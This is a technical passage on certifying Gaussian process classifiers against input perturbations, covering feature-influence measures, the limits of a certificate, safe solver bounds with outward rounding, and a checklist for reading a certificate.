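The same bounds can show which features affect a prediction. For coordinate i, Blaas and colleagues take two one-sided boxes around the test point x*. In T₊, coordinate i can rise by up to γ, and in T₋ it can fall by up to γ. All other coordinates stay fixed. The influence of the coordinate is

Δ = [π_max(T₊) − π_max(T₋)] + [π_min(T₊) − π_min(T₋)].

A positive Δ means that raising the feature tends to raise the class probability. If the probability is linear in the feature with slope s, Δ is 2γs, so for small γ, Δ is proportional to the local slope.

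The sign of Δ can change as γ increases. In the two-point example at x* = 1.5 with γ = 0.5, the probability of class 1 ranges from 0.591 to 0.632 in the right-hand box and from 0.632 to 0.643 in the left-hand box. This gives Δ ≈ −0.05, because moving right leads away from the training data. With γ = 3, the left-hand box includes inputs of class 2, where the probability falls to 0.357, but it never falls below one half in the right-hand box. This gives Δ ≈ 0.13, which correctly associates larger x with class 1.

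Something similar happened on Synthetic2D, where Blaas and colleagues compared their measure Δ with LIME, which explains a classifier's predictions by fitting linear approximations around individual inputs. They averaged the results over 50 test points. LIME associated class 1 with lower values of the first coordinate and higher values of the second, which is the wrong way round. Δ gave a similar answer when γ was small, but the right direction when γ was 2.0. After rescaling, the centres of the two clouds are about 1.9 apart in each coordinate, so boxes of length 2.0 can reach from one centre to the other. On SPAM, where the classifier is close to linear, the local and global analyses agreed.

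The choice of γ therefore determines whether Δ describes the classifier near the test points or over a wider region. A small γ is the better choice for measuring the effect of small changes, even if the sign of Δ differs from the overall trend. Averaging can also hide the effect of a feature that raises the probability at some inputs and lowers it at others.

Unlike LIME's estimates, Δ has guaranteed bounds. The search bounds each of the four extremes to within ε, so Δ lies in an interval at most 4ε wide. With ε = 0.01, the interval can be 0.04 wide, which may be too wide to determine the sign of a weak influence.

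On MNIST358, the measure identified a patch to the left of a handwritten 3, where extra strokes would make it look like an 8. Turning those pixels white lowered the probability of class 3 from 0.58 to 0.40. Patanè and colleagues then used the influences to build adversarial examples for six randomly selected images from MNIST358 and F-MNIST-TSP, changing an increasing number of pixels and recording when the predicted class changed. Choosing pixels by LIME's estimates instead required more changes on every image, and more than three times as many on some, which made the classifier look more robust. The counts found with Δ are not proven minimums, because Δ measures one pixel at a time and another combination might need fewer.

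The adversarial digits differed from the originals in places that matter to a human reader, such as the gap that separates a 3 from an 8. For the clothes, changing pixels at the border of the image was enough. SIFT selects patches that stand out in the image, whether or not the classifier depends on them, so the δ measurements on clothes may have left out some pixels an attacker would choose.

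## What a certificate covers and how it can mislead

In the two-point example, the search proved that the computed probability of class 1 is above 0.54 at every x in [0.5, 2.5]. The proof holds only for that classifier, with its training data, kernel, link function and Laplace approximation fixed.

Changing any of these details can make the claim false. If the user shortens the kernel's length-scale from 1 to 0.8 and retrains on the same two points, the probability at x = 2.5 falls from 0.549 to 0.525. The user also needs a new certificate after training on new data or optimising the hyper-parameters again.

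Errors during training do not invalidate a certificate, because the stored weights t and matrix S define the model whether or not the training algorithm converged.

### The approximate posterior

Blaas and colleagues state in a footnote that their class probabilities come from the Gaussian approximation. In the two-point example, the exact Bayesian probability also has a closed form, because each label is the sign of a latent value plus standard normal noise:

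π_exact(x) = 1/2 + 0.333 [arcsin(k(x, 1)/2) − arcsin(k(x, −1)/2)].

| Probability of class 1 over [0.5, 2.5] | Laplace | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.549 | 0.554 |
| Largest | 0.643 | 0.656 |

The claim for 0.54 is true of both the Laplace model and the exact posterior, but a certificate that the probability stays below 0.65 would be correct only for the Laplace model.

With more training points, the user can compare the classifier with a long Monte Carlo run at the worst input the search found and at a few others. If the difference is larger than the certificate's margin, EP may help, since it was closer to the Monte Carlo reference on all three data sets Blaas and colleagues tested. Agreement at a few inputs is evidence, but a proof would need a bound on the approximation error over the whole region.

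### Wrong and badly calibrated predictions

The width of the probability range does not depend on the true labels, so the range can be narrow even when the classifier is wrong at x* and throughout the box around it. The models that Patanè and colleagues trained misclassified between about 2% and 15% of test inputs.

For neural networks, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports the share of test points that are both certified and correctly classified, which is a more informative figure. If 80 of 100 test points are certified but six of those are misclassified, this share is 74%.

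A certified lower bound of 0.9 applies to the classifier's output, which may differ from how often class 1 occurs. A classifier is calibrated if about 90% of the inputs to which it gives a probability near 0.9 belong to class 1, and similarly for other probabilities. The user can check this on held-out data. Suppose only 150 of 200 held-out inputs with outputs near 0.9 belong to class 1. The user can then correct the outputs with an increasing function h for which h(0.9) = 0.75. The corrected outputs also have a certified bound, because if π(x) > 0.9 throughout T, then h(π(x)) > 0.75 throughout T. However, calibration describes typical inputs, so it may not hold for the worst-case inputs an attacker would choose from T.

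### Changes outside the region

A second photograph of the same shirt would probably differ slightly in most of its 196 pixels, so a certificate that lets only ten vary would not cover it. Many small changes can together change the predicted class even when ten cannot. For example, if the latent mean starts at 0.5 and each pixel can lower it by 0.01, changing ten pixels leaves it at 0.4, but changing 51 lowers it to −0.01, which changes the predicted class.

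An attack that can change every coordinate can show whether the fixed coordinates matter. To certify against changes in those coordinates too, the user can let all coordinates vary and reduce γ until the bound on the unsplit box is high enough. If the threshold is one half, a bound on the mean is enough.

#### Shifts, lighting and rotation

Boxes describe some everyday changes badly. When a digit moves by one pixel, pixels along its edge can jump from black to white, so a box with γ = 0.1 does not contain the shifted image, while a box with γ = 1 contains every possible image. A box that allows the whole image to brighten by 0.2 also allows every pattern of noise up to that size, and the classifier may get one of those patterns wrong even if it classifies brightened images well.

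For brightness, a region with one parameter works better. The image becomes x* + av, where every entry of v is 1 and a runs from −0.2 to 0.2, assuming no pixel reaches its limits. With the squared-exponential kernel, the weighted squared distance to each training point is quadratic in a, so the straight-line bounds on the kernel add up to a single parabola in a. Although all 196 pixels change, the search only has to split the interval for a.

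Rotation changes pixels nonlinearly, but the user can divide the range of angles into short intervals, bound each pixel over each interval, and certify the resulting boxes. None of these regions covers a new kind of object, such as a shoe given to a classifier trained on shirts.

Preprocessing also affects what γ means. Patanè and colleagues standardised the spam features, so γ = 0.1 is a tenth of a feature's standard deviation. Their image certificates apply to the reduced 14 × 14 images, not the originals.

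#### Inputs between the test points

Certificates at the 50 test points of a robustness experiment would cover almost none of the input space. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, 50 boxes with γ = 0.05 fill at most five billionths of the volume.

Certificates at randomly chosen test points support a statistical estimate of how many inputs from the same source can be certified. If more than 5.8% could not be certified, the chance of certifying all 50 inputs in a random sample would be below 5%. For a proof about a new input, the user has to run the search on a box around it. An input already inside a certified box is protected only up to the box's edges. In the two-point example, an input at 2.4 has a guarantee against moves of up to 0.1 to the right.

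### Solver and rounding errors

The bounds so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers and solvers stop when they are close enough to the answer. *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (Neumaier and Shcherbina, 2004) gives an example of a linear problem with integer variables on which many leading solvers fail.

Solver error can invalidate the variance bounds. If the solver stops early on the quadratic programme for Σ_U, it may return a value slightly above the true minimum of rᵀSr, which can make Σ_U too small.

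#### Safe bounds from dual solutions

A safe bound uses the solver's output but does not depend on its accuracy. Suppose the problem is to minimise cᵀz subject to Az ≥ b, where each z_j lies between known limits l_j and u_j. Take any vector y with no negative entries, and let d = c − Aᵀy. Then every allowed z satisfies

cᵀz = yᵀAz + dᵀz ≥ yᵀb + Σ_j min(d_j l_j, d_j u_j),

where Σ_j denotes a sum over the variables. The tightest bound comes from the solution of the dual problem, which solvers usually return with the main solution. A less accurate y gives a looser bound, but still a valid one.

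For example, the minimum of 2z₁ + 3z₂ is 2 when z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1 and both variables lie between 0 and 10. The best y is 2. If the solver returns y = 2.001, using 2.001 as the lower bound would be wrong because it exceeds the minimum. The vector d is then (−0.001, 0.999), so the sum subtracts 0.01 from 2.001, which gives a safe bound of 1.991.

With upper limits of 1,000 instead of 10, the safe bound would be only 1.001. In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) point out that infinite limits can make the bound useless. The variance programmes avoid this problem because the inputs, distances and kernel values have finite ranges over a box.

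The quadratic programme needs one more step. For any fixed r̂, such as the solver's answer,

rᵀSr ≥ 2r̂ᵀSr − r̂ᵀSr̂,

because (r − r̂)ᵀS(r − r̂) is never negative. The right-hand side is linear in r, so the safe bound for linear programmes applies. The inequality requires S to be positive semidefinite, and rounding can make the stored matrix violate this slightly. Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, check this condition for their own matrices with a factorisation in interval arithmetic.

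#### Outward rounding

Interval arithmetic represents each number by a lower and an upper limit. With outward rounding, every operation rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true value always lies between them.

In the two-point example, the weakest bound after one split uses a latent mean of 0.1489 and the prior variance of 1, so computing it requires no solver. Working to three decimals, the mean rounds down to 0.148 and √2 rounds up to 1.415. Their quotient rounds down to 0.104, and Φ(0.104) rounds down to 0.541, which is still above 0.54.

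Several tools support such calculations:

- *check GPclass* runs in Matlab, for which the INTLAB toolbox provides directed rounding. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) includes a short INTLAB program that computes a rigorous lower bound.
- *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an exact solving mode that uses directed rounding with dual solutions.
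- *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) presents a method that gives a proved limit on how far a solution is from the optimum.

Hoen and Gleixner checked SCIP's decisions to stop exploring parts of a branch-and-bound tree. They found no errors on 55 of 57 easy problems and 25 of 50 problems chosen for numerical difficulty. About 0.005% of the decisions in the difficult set were wrong. Their problems had whole-number variables, so these rates may not apply to Gaussian process bounds. Even when the error rate is low, one wrongly discarded box can make a certificate false.

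#### The deployed program

A certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic can still fail for the program that makes the predictions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neural networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the computer's calculations. Verifiers that correctly bounded the networks' outputs in exact arithmetic missed this behaviour.

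Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image networks, but only for input changes of about two millionths or less. Murray then modified a digit classifier by adding huge constants, which cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic. This made rounding errors about a million times larger, and 24 of 9,549 certified images had a nearby image that the network classified differently.

Large weights t with opposite signs can cause the same problem in a Gaussian process classifier. Rounding while adding the terms of the latent mean causes an error of at most roughly

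N u (|t₁|k(x, x₁) + … + |t_N|k(x, x_N)),

where u is the largest relative error from one rounding. If N is 1,000 and the sum in brackets is also 1,000, the limit is about 0.06 in single precision and 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision. The user can subtract this limit from μ_L, along with a similar allowance for errors in the kernel values.

### Features from a neural network

A deep kernel applies an ordinary kernel k₀ to features h(x) that a neural network computes, so k(x, x′) = k₀(h(x), h(x′)). As a function of the original input, this kernel generally doesn't meet the conditions for the straight-line bounds. Those bounds can still certify a box in feature space, but the user then needs to know which input changes keep the features inside that box.

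A neural network verifier can provide this link by bounding each feature over a box of inputs. The Gaussian process bounds then apply to the resulting box of features. The result is valid but may be loose, because the feature box can contain combinations that no input produces. For example, suppose x runs from −1 to 1, the features are h₁ = x and h₂ = −x, and the latent mean is close to 0.5 + h₁ + h₂. The mean is about 0.5 for every input, but it ranges from about −1.5 to 2.5 over the feature box.

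Splitting the input interval into ten equal pieces raises the lower bound to about 0.3, because each feature then varies by only 0.2 within a piece. Splitting only the feature box keeps the impossible combinations of feature values.

A limit on how much the network can stretch distances also works. If the limit is 50, an input change of length 0.01 moves the features by at most 0.5.

### Distance from the true function

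A certificate bounds what the model computes, but the model may be far from the process that generated the data. *Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) bounds the distance between the model and that process for regression. It assumes that each observation is y = f(x) + v, where the noise v has mean zero and absolute value at most σ_v.

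Let Y be the vector of observations, and let G = (K + σ_n²I)⁻¹, where the user chooses σ_n. The posterior mean is w(x)ᵀY, with weights w(x) = Gr(x). Its error is at most the error it would have with noise-free data plus the largest possible effect of the noise:

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ s(x)√(B² − c) + σ_v(|w₁(x)| + … + |w_N(x)|).

Here s(x) is the posterior standard deviation, and B is an upper bound on the norm of f in the kernel's function space. Functions that vary in ways that are unlikely under the kernel have large norms. The constant c is the smallest value of (Y − V)ᵀG(Y − V) over all noise vectors V whose entries are within ±σ_v.

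Positive and negative noise values partly cancel, so a second bound replaces the last term with the usually smaller σ_v‖w(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ)). This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ at any one input. Reed and colleagues extend it to a region by taking its largest value there, but that does not guarantee that it holds at all inputs simultaneously with the same probability. The first bound holds at every input simultaneously.

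For a simulated two-dimensional linear system, the average error and bounds were:

| Kernel | Actual error | Bound that always holds | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Deep kernel | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The result requires a continuously differentiable kernel, a known limit on the noise and a valid B. The data alone cannot establish B, because f may vary sharply between the training points. With s(x) = 0.1 and c = 3, raising B from 2 to 10 increases the first term from 0.1 to about 0.98. For deep kernels, Reed and colleagues argue that the ordinary kernel's B should still be large enough, but do not prove it. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes other error bounds whose constants also depend on the function space, the kernel and the noise.

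In regression, the two kinds of bound can be combined. For example, if the model's mean is above 0.8 throughout T and its error there is at most 0.3, the true function is above 0.5 throughout T. The theorem does not cover Laplace or EP classifiers, which learn from class labels instead of noisy measurements of the latent function.

### A checklist for reading a certificate

The answers below are for the claim that the probability of class 1 stays above 0.54 in the two-point example.

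| Question | Answer for the example |
|---|---|
| Which trained model does it cover? | Two training points, length-scale 1, probit link with λ = 1, Laplace approximation |
| Which inputs does it cover? | Every x from 0.5 to 2.5. At x = 2.7 the probability is 0.535 |
| Which coordinates stay fixed? | None, as there is only one |
| Does it rest on a proved bound or on tested inputs? | A proved lower bound of 0.542. The lowest tested value is 0.549 |
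| Would the exact posterior give the same answer? | Yes, its minimum is 0.554 |
| Are the predictions correct and calibrated? | Unknown, as there are no test data |
| Does the region match the changes expected in use? | Only if the input stays within 1 unit of 1.5 |
| Could numerical errors reverse the result? | Rounding the final calculation outward to three decimals still gives 0.541, and no solver is needed |
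| Does a neural network compute the features? | No |
| Is there a bound on the distance from the truth? | No |
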